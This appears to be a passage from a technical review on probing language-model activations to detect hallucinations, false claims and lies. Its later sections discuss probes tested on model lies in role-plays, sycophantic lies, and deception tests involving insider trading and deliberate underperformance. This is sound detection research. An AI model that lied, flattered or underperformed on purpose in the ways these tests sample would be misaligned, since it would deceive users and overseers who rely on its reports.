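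Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, tested open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their probes needed only one answer from the model and used up to 100 times less computation than methods that compare many answers. The researchers describe the probes' performance as comparable to that of those methods, a more modest claim than Obeso and colleagues make. Both groups agree that a probe can replace the extra answers.

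### Does the reader have to be the writer?

Every probe so far in this section read the activations of the model it was meant to check, as a self-diagnostic would. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead probed a separate "observer" model, which reads a document, a question about it and another model's response, but generates nothing. A linear probe on the observer's middle-layer activations, averaged over the tokens of the response, estimates whether the response contains anything the document doesn't support.

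The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses in which people had marked unsupported passages, and tested it on 2,700 more. Six models had written the responses, including GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot read. The AUROC was 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter observer model and 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

Pooling the six writers somewhat inflates these figures. GPT-4's responses contained unsupported material 9% of the time and Mistral-7B's 56% of the time, so a probe could score higher by recognizing which model wrote a response. When each writer's responses were scored separately, the larger observer averaged 0.857, with 0.811 for GPT-4 and 0.916 for Llama-2-13B.

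The observers' activations contained more information about unsupported claims than their answers did. When the researchers asked the same four observers directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, the probability of "yes" gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73. They used a single question and didn't tune its wording, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

It makes sense that a second model can do this job. If the document gives the year of a merger as 2014 and the response gives it as 2016, the observer can find the error from the text alone, without knowing how the writer came to put 2016. A probe on the observer's activations just before the response had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, because there was no claim to check yet. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a probe on the writers' own activations under the same conditions, so they can't say whether it would have done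 better.

If a model writes from memory that a minor official was born on 3 March, nothing in the text shows whether it recalled the date or made it up. Any trace of the difference should be in that model's activations. A second model reading the text may have learned nothing about the official in training, or may have learned about him when the first model didn't.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used either the model's own activations at the end of the question or those of another model that had read the same question. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions.

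On the full sets, a model's own activations were not generally better than another model's at predicting its errors. This may be because the models tend to fail on the same questions. On the factual sets, any two of them were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so if Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will fail, that is also good evidence that Llama will.

The researchers then scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations now predicted its success better than another model's did. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B, this advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that the signal reflects whether the model has found the fact in its memory. On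 math questions, a model's own activations had no such advantage, and on one of the two datasets, other models' activations often predicted its success better.

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have some private information about their own factual recall. The signal is faint, though. The percentages they report imply that even a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions where models disagreed, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on all the questions. Servedio and colleagues' 59% is consistent with this. Both tests exclude most of what a probe can gain from knowing which questions are hard, and the probes have little signal left without it.

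These probes used only the question, and including the answer might reveal more. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and tested each probe on long answers written by the other four. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. Most of the errors in these answers were errors of memory, since the models had no document to work from. Han and colleagues likewise used smaller open models to check the output of other models.

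Most of what current probes detect seems to be available to any similar model that reads the text. The probes may largely be recognizing the kinds of claims that language models get wrong, such as exact dates for obscure people. That is a useful warning, but it is closer to a second model's assessment of the text than to a check on the internal processing of the model that wrote it. Two models trained on much the same web pages may also share a misconception.

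A customer of a closed model could still benefit by running its answers through an open model and probing the open model's internal states, but the open model has to be good enough. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, larger models were better at checking other models' answers, and every probe did worse on answers from larger models. The researchers suggest that a small model can't confirm a true claim about something it has never learned.

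## Which false claims look like true ones from the inside?

The probes in the last section seemed to detect mostly the kinds of claims that language models tend to get wrong, such as exact dates for obscure people. But models also make false claims about people who appear constantly in their training data. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that internal signals mostly fail to catch those errors.

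### A guess and a wrong association

Suppose a model has to finish the sentence "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". It has learned nothing about her, so it adds a plausible city, such as Portland. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated error because nothing the model learned links her to the answer.

Now suppose the model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and "Chicago" often appear together in text. This is an associated error. The model relies on a link that it did learn, but the link doesn't answer this question. The same link would produce a true sentence if the prompt asked where Obama taught law. (The paper's own example of a true sentence is that Obama studied in Chicago. He studied elsewhere, so this looks like an associated error too.)

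An unassociated error is close to what the first section called a confabulation. An associated error may be a sincere error, but a model that completes one sentence with "Chicago" might still answer "Honolulu" to a differently worded question. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) had already made a similar distinction. In some errors, the early layers retrieve nothing useful about the subject, while in others they retrieve plenty but the later layers fail to select the right item.

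### Sorting errors by hiding the name

Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database. They left out places, which can have several right answers (a city, a state or a country), so the Obama and Johnston examples are only illustrations. Two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed sentences such as "The name of the father of … is" by generating the most probable token at each step.

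To sort the wrong answers, the researchers ran each prompt again and blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so the model had to finish the sentence without information from the name. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ before the block and $q_i$ its probability afterwards, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the distribution moved:

$$\text{JS} = \frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

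The divergence is zero if nothing changes and about 0.69 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. Suppose blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.80 to 0.10. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the divergence is about 0.28. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.10 to 0.05, the divergence is only about 0.005.

A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

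Associated errors were therefore 16% of all errors, but this share depends on the threshold, which is the average dependence on the name among correct answers. Some correct answers fall below that average, and a wrong answer that depends on the name as much as they do counts as unassociated. A lower threshold would raise the share of associated errors.

### What the detectors catch

The researchers then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits.

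| AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Results were similar for Mistral, where the last-token probe scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones, and the answer's probability scored 0.89 and 0.46.

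Wikipedia page views detected unassociated errors about as well as the answer's probability did, even though they involve no measurement of the model. Knowing that the person is obscure is enough to predict most of these errors.

At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and falsely flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and falsely flagged 32% of correct answers. A probe trained and tested on a mixture of both had an AUROC of about 0.8, so a single overall figure can hide a large difference between the two kinds of error.

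Cheang and colleagues also tried to train LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors, 28% of those that led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore did not usefully distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions that led to them.

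### Why the wrong answer looks normal

Geva and others (2023) described how a model recalls a fact about a person in three steps. In the early layers, the activations at the person's name gain information about that person. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The later layers then extract the answer.

Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step in turn by corrupting the activations at the name, blocking attention from the name, and corrupting the activations at the last token. The output changed about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors. The model seems to produce "Chicago" through the same steps it would use to produce a true answer.

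The activations differ in the same way. Those at the person's name are about equally large for correct answers and associated errors, but around 5% smaller for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. Less information about an obscure person then reaches the last token.

At the last token, the activations for different prompts start out with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 because the prompts share a template. They spread apart as information about each person reaches that token. By layer 25, the average similarity is about 0.2 among correct answers and also among associated errors. It is still about 0.5 among unassociated errors, whose activations mostly reflect the template. Unassociated errors therefore form a cluster that a linear probe can separate from the correct answers, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers.

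Strong information about a person also concentrates the model's output probabilities on a few names or dates linked to that person, so entropy is low both for correct answers and for wrong answers drawn from those names or dates.

A model also has to have read a fair amount about someone before it can learn a wrong association. When the researchers sorted people into three groups by page views, 94% of the answers about the least-viewed group were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed group, the figures were 34%, 52% and 14%. Associated errors thus made up 29% of the errors about well-known people, and their share could be similar in ordinary use if users ask mostly about such people. A detector that caught every unassociated error and nothing else would still pass 1,406 false answers along with the 3,506 correct ones. (A later section works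 out what the absence of a warning is worth.)

### How firm the result is

The study covers two small models that completed short sentences about four kinds of fact. Nobody seems to have repeated the sorting on a larger model. The result also may not apply to long answers, where a model can also make mistakes by building on its own earlier sentences.

The sorting rule also partly determines the result. It selects errors that depend on attention from the name, so these errors naturally show strong attention from it. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the other two interventions for independent support. The rule probably affects the answer probabilities too. Hiding a name makes the most difference when the name had pushed the model strongly toward particular answers, so the rule tends to select confident errors. If so, the AUROC of 0.49 for probability partly reflects how the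 researchers chose the errors.

The last-token probe's 0.69 is low but clearly above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the activations contain some information that separates associated errors from correct answers. The probes also seem to have used only activations from the prompt, before the model wrote its answer. Orgad and others found the strongest signal at the answer itself, so a probe on the token "Chicago" might do better.

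### Recognizing a name is not knowing the answer

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal in models that tracks whether a name is familiar. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few directions (often called features) from a large learned set. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns its directions without labels, and the researchers look afterwards for directions that match a property of interest.

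Researchers asked the Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, one direction in the models' internal states was active mostly on known entities and another mostly on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity direction, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and an invented film called *20 Angry Men* activated the unknown-entity one.

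These directions also affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction led it to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" direction also reduced the second step of recall, the later layers' attention to the name. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

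A model can recognize a name without knowing the particular fact it is asked for. Researchers at Anthropic traced such an error in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. But when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write.

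Karpathy is well known for his work on deep learning, so this looks like an associated error. Some of the familiar-name features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. But these features were weaker for Karpathy than for Michael Jordan when the question was about Jordan's sport, so their strength may be of some use in detecting such errors. The researchers had to make large changes to get clear effects, and they caution that the features explain only part of the behavior.

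A model's internal states may also reflect familiarity with things other than names. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B for details about BBC headlines from 2020, which it had probably seen in training, and from 2024, after its release. A probe on its activations distinguished the two groups with about 80% accuracy. The researchers matched the headlines for length and general meaning, but the probe could still have used differences between the events of the two years.

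### Confident errors despite knowing the answer

Cheang and colleagues did not check whether the model could have given the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied only errors where it could:

1. They kept questions that the model answered correctly every time, both when it drew tokens at random and when it took the most probable one.
2. They asked the same questions in a different setting. In one, the user explains that they need help with a big school project.
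3. They kept the cases where the model now gave a wrong answer, and measured its certainty.

They measured certainty by the first token's probability, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the "certain" side. These percentages cover only errors that the changed settings produced, so they don't show how often high-certainty errors occur in ordinary use.

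"Certain" also covers a wide range of probabilities. For Mistral's base model, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, which is only moderate confidence. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% were at 0.9 or higher, which fits the loss of calibration after post-training. Certainty on errors was about the same in Gemma-2-27B as in the 9B version, or slightly higher.

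Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA overlapped by 27% between the two settings the researchers compared, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by under 4%, so the confident errors were not just noise. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) likewise found that errors a model repeats in every sample do not become rarer in larger models, and may become more common.

Probes can learn to detect some of the errors a model makes confidently even though it encodes the correct answer, but they need suitable training examples. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained probes specifically on such errors, and these probes outperformed general-purpose methods by only 1% to 5%.

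### When a strong association beats the right clue

A model can also choose a false answer because one clue in the question is strongly associated with that answer. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The clues are that the musician is associated with Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway. One explanation is that the record label is linked more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart in the training text.

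To test whether frequent exposure creates such links, the researchers trained three models further on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. Each pair shared facts, but one person's version of a fact could appear more often than the other's. As the exposure became more unequal, the measured preference for the person whose version was more frequent rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, but only from near zero to 0.06 in Llama-3.2.

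A strong association doesn't mean that an answer is wrong. Researchers asked a model to describe each of two scientists and counted how often it mentioned an attribute that applied to both. The gap between the two scientists averaged 34 percentage points for questions the model got wrong and 32 for those it got right. A detector that measured only the strength of the association would therefore do little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

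Tong and colleagues instead remove the words that most affect the model's choice and measure the effect of the remaining words. If "Warner Bros. Records" had caused a wrong choice, removing it should make the model switch to Stewart, based on the clue about the All-Stars. If the model had chosen correctly because of the All-Stars, removing that clue should leave it with no clear choice. A classifier learns to distinguish the two patterns.

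They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with questions about scientists. A separate check had shown that the model knew the facts needed to answer them. Removing clues had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe and 0.52 for semantic entropy. The two lower figures are close to Cheang and colleagues' figures for associated errors, although the two groups defined their errors differently. Removing clues requires many extra runs of the model and a second candidate answer for comparison. It is also less useful for math word problems, where its AUROC was 0.75 and one activation-based method reached 0.81.

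Stronger models make similar errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used *Scientist QA*, a set of questions that require a choice between two scientists, and also tested the two underlying facts separately. One configuration of Claude got both facts right for 76% of the questions, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These errors made up 61% of all its errors. Outsiders can't test whether a probe would have caught them, because they don't have access to Claude's activations.

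### How much of the signal is recall?

In small models that answer short factual questions, token probabilities and probes seem to indicate mostly whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether what it recalls is true. A model that has learned a lot about a person is more often right about them, so a recall signal can still have a high AUROC for errors in general.

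Some results suggest that probes detect more than recall. A model may well have learned the misconceptions in TruthfulQA as associations. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that log probability was barely better than chance on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.54, while a probe that compares activations between layers reached 0.73. But several other methods that read internal states were also close to chance, so the advantage depends on the method.

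Tong and colleagues' results on TriviaQA are harder to reconcile with the recall explanation. They classified 48% of the errors as wrong knowledge, meaning that the model had settled on a false answer, but Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. Tong and colleagues based the classification on the model's answers rather than its internal processing. They also don't report the probe's score for the wrong-knowledge errors alone, so most of its score may have come from the other errors.

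When an error comes from a wrong association, the signals can miss it, much as a flow meter's self-test can miss drifted calibration. The meter's parts work normally, so only a comparison with an outside reference can show that its reading is wrong. Tong and colleagues tried such a comparison on the questions whose facts the model knew. A program that checked both candidate answers against the scientists' full profiles had an AUROC of 0.93, slightly higher than removing clues and far higher than the probe.

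## Does a probe trained on one subject work on another?

Researchers have to label claims as true or false before they can train a probe on them, but users most need warnings about claims that nobody has checked. A useful probe therefore has to work on subjects and kinds of sentences outside its training data. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, trained on five topics, worked on statements about a sixth. But a probe of the same design failed when other researchers inserted the word "not" into statements.

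### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion weights. They then changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which makes true statements false and false ones true.

| Accuracy across three layers | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
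| Affirmative statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after extra training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

For the first two rows, the researchers trained the probes only on affirmative statements about other topics. For the last row, they added to the training data the affirmative versions of the test statements and several hundred negated statements about the other subject in the table, but accuracy was still not far above chance.

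An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probe must have detected some difference between the true and false negated statements but assigned the labels the wrong way round. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that it had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

### A direction that flips

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation of a statement in dataset $i$ as

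$$\hat a = \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation for that dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

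If all the training statements are affirmative, $p$ is always 1, so a probe can't distinguish the two directions and learns their sum, $t_G + t_P$. Suppose we have subtracted the averages and the directions are perpendicular, with made-up lengths of 1 for $t_G$ and 1.2 for $t_P$.

| Statement | Activation | Score along $t_G + t_P$ | Score along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | $t_G + t_P$ | 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 | 1 |
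| Affirmative, false | $-t_G - t_P$ | −2.44 | −1 |
| Negated, true | $t_G - t_P$ | 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 | 1 |
| Negated, false | $-t_G + t_P$ | 0.44 | −1 |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Real activations also vary for other reasons, so a real probe would classify some negated statements correctly, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did. If $t_P$ were as long as $t_G$, the probe would give every negated statement a score of zero, and if $t_P$ were shorter, the probe would classify them correctly by a smaller margin.

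The remedy is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. If a share $q$ of the training statements is negated, a difference-of-means probe points along

$$t_G + (1-2q)\,t_P$$

so $t_P$ cancels out when $q$ is one half. This may also explain why extra training helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. For the test on scientific facts, only 550 of their roughly 16,600 training statements were negated, a share of about 3%. With the made-up lengths, that changes the score of a true negated statement only from −0.44 to about −0.34, and the probe would need more than 15% negated statements to get it right. Their probe was a small neural network, which isn't limited to one direction, so this can't be the whole explanation.

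Bürger and colleagues tested the idea mainly on the chat version of LLaMA3-8B. They estimated both directions from five topics and tested them on a sixth. Along $t_G$, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts.

Their classifier combines $t_G$ with a second direction that identifies negated sentences, because these need a slightly different threshold. It correctly classified 94% of the statements on unseen topics, while ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data correctly classified 95%. On this test, the balanced data seem to have mattered more than the special classifier. Their classifier was only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations than on English statements.

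The special classifier did outperform logistic regression on lies that the model told in role-plays, sorting them from truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79%. In one role-play, the model is an estate agent who needs to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. In the matching honest version, the house has no termites.

The agent's reply is almost the same in both versions, so the classifier must have used information from the rest of the conversation. It may have detected the contradiction with the facts about the house, or only that the prompt gave the agent a reason to lie. The test also left out half of the 208 replies because they were neither clearly lies nor clearly truthful.

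### Larger models

Whether a probe works on negated statements may depend on the model as well as the training data. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the stronger models, the four types of probe tested gave similar results.

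Bao and colleagues conclude that the models, rather than the probes, were at fault in earlier work, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. In the formula above, $t_P$ would be shorter relative to $t_G$ in those models. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change between a model with 13 billion weights and one with 70 billion. In the smaller model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the larger model the two directions were the same.

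However, this study counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would count even though it would be nearly useless as a detector. The count of topics therefore shows that the ranking stops being reversed in larger models, but not that it becomes good. Bao and colleagues also report that probes trained on simple statements carry over to question answering.

### Training on forty datasets

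In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a single boundary between true and false that would work across tasks. A hyperplane is the flat boundary at right angles to a probe's direction, where the score is zero. They first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA. A logistic regression probe on the chat version of Llama 2 7B was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on those eight datasets.

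They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds: summarization, sentence completion, and short questions answered from memory. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means, compared with 65% for asking the model. Ten examples from each training dataset worked about as well as 800, so the gain came from the variety of datasets rather than the number of examples.

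The difference-of-means probe reached 77% accuracy on Mistral-7B and 74% on Llama 2 13B. On the 13B model, that was only about one point better than asking the model directly, which was right 73% of the time. The researchers took many of their false answers from multiple-choice options or had GPT-4 write them. Servedio and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained to recognize such falsehoods may do much worse on a model's own mistakes.

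### A rule that never looks inside the model

Good scores on a benchmark that mixes tasks can come from a cue unrelated to truth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a cue in RAGTruth, a popular collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied material. Human annotators marked whether each text contained anything false or unsupported. The collection mixes question answering, summarizing, and writing text from structured data.

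Models make many more errors when they write from structured data than in the other two tasks. The researchers therefore compared published detectors with a rule that flags every text from the structured-data task and no others.

| Detector, tested on Llama 2 7B's texts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Flag everything written from structured data | 0.71 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 |
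| ReDeEP | 0.73–0.75 |

ReDeEP, which earlier work had presented as the best detector, measures how much the model draws on the supplied material and how much it adds from memory.

A rule that flags every text written from structured data gets an AUROC of 0.71 because those texts contain errors more often. The paper's results imply that 82% of them had errors in the test set, compared with about 35% and 34% of the texts from the other two tasks. If each task has the same number of texts, the rule flags 54% of the faulty texts and 12% of the sound ones. The AUROC of a detector with only one threshold is half of one plus the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which here is (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.71.

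Within a single task, the rule gives every text the same score, so it can't tell them apart. ReDeEP was not much better there, with AUROCs of 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. A detector that reads activations could easily pick up the cue, because the structured data are in JSON, a distinctive format. A linear probe recognized that format from the model's activations without error.

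Some signal remained within each task, where logistic regression on activations scored 0.64 to 0.69. When the researchers applied it to SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied passages, its score fell to 0.51. None of the five methods they tried there scored above 0.55.

Probes trained on one RAGTruth task also did poorly on the others, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 for logistic regression. This is only weak evidence that probes transfer badly, because the same probes reached just 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on and so had little signal to carry over. The researchers had chosen the settings that worked best on the mixture, and these were evidently poor for the separate tasks.

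Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that transfer to new data is not currently achievable and that researchers should look for narrower kinds of error. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and others also doubt that there is one general signal, and argue that a probe carries over only between tasks that need similar skills. But Obeso and colleagues' probes did carry over to medical questions outside their training data. The results may differ because of the model, the amount of training text, or the similarity among long factual answers.

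### From English to Arabic

Translating a question changes nearly every token but keeps the subject the same. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) translated 772 TruthfulQA questions into Arabic, had six models answer them in both languages, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. They then trained a small neural network to detect false answers in one language and tested it in both.

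The detector uses measurements of how much the activations and attention change from layer to layer, along with summaries of the token probabilities, rather than a truth direction.

| AUROC | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
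| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Each transferred detector should be compared with one trained in the test language. By that comparison, Phi-4-mini's detector scores almost as well after transfer in either direction, although the paper's text describes a loss in every model. Aya's detector works nearly as well in Arabic when trained in English, but its score in English falls from 0.83 to 0.57 when it is trained in Arabic. Detectors do worst on ALLaM and SILMA, which developers built or adapted for Arabic, and SILMA's scores are below chance in both directions.

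The researchers suggest that models trained on many languages represent them more similarly. The pattern in the table fits this explanation but can't establish it, because the six models also differ in size, design and training data. For transfer to work, the researchers had to rescale the measurements separately in each language, because Arabic answers had systematically lower token probabilities. Using such a detector in a new language would therefore first require a batch of answers in that language, though not labels for them.

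Alansari and colleagues also tested transfer to HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC of 0.72 on HalluScore, while one trained on HalluScore itself had only 0.57. The reported scores imply that Phi-4-mini answered only about nine of the 206 test questions correctly, so both AUROCs are very uncertain and the difference between them is weak evidence of good transfer.

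### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute can be right. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work for almost every kind of claim, some that work for only one kind, and others in between. A probe trained on one kind of claim would learn a mixture of them.

To test this, they collected true and false claims of five kinds:

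- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims of each of the first four kinds, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. Gemini made the false versions in several ways, including changing a number or swapping a name, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "not". The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

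The researchers added two kinds of lie. In the sycophantic lies, described in the first section, the model abandons its own answer for that of a user who claims expertise. In the "expectation-inverted" set, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. They also used three earlier tests of deception, which involve insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

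| Training data (Llama-3.3-70B) | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from the same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional claims | Empirical claims | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | New examples from each domain | Close to the best single-domain probe |

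Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four and on most of the earlier deception tests, but they performed close to chance on the two new kinds of lie. Probes from earlier studies also failed on these lies. The results were similar for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The 0.28 is a reversal, like the one Levinstein and Herrmann found with negation. Here the researchers reversed the labels themselves, so a probe that had learned to call true statements lies would naturally misjudge ordinary facts. (The next section considers what this set implies about belief.)

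The last row of the table is the main evidence for a general direction. One linear probe, trained on examples from every domain, worked on all of them, including those where transfer had failed. But the probe didn't simply learn factual truth, because in one domain true statements are labeled as lies.

To show that general and narrow directions both exist, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Accuracy with the first direction alone ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading.

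After five directions for all domains and nine more for smaller groups of domains were deleted, new probes trained on single domains were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. Even a probe with a perfect score on one domain could therefore have learned a direction that works only in that domain, rather than the general one.

### When two directions count as similar

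Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes' directions is a poor guide to whether the probes detect different things. The cosine was near zero, meaning the directions were almost at right angles, for most pairs of domains, whether or not probes transferred well between them.

The trouble is that two probes can have quite different weights in the thousands of directions along which activations hardly vary. The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine,

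$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\,\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data.

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, so the probes seem nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25), or 0.60, because the probes agree on the number that varies far more.

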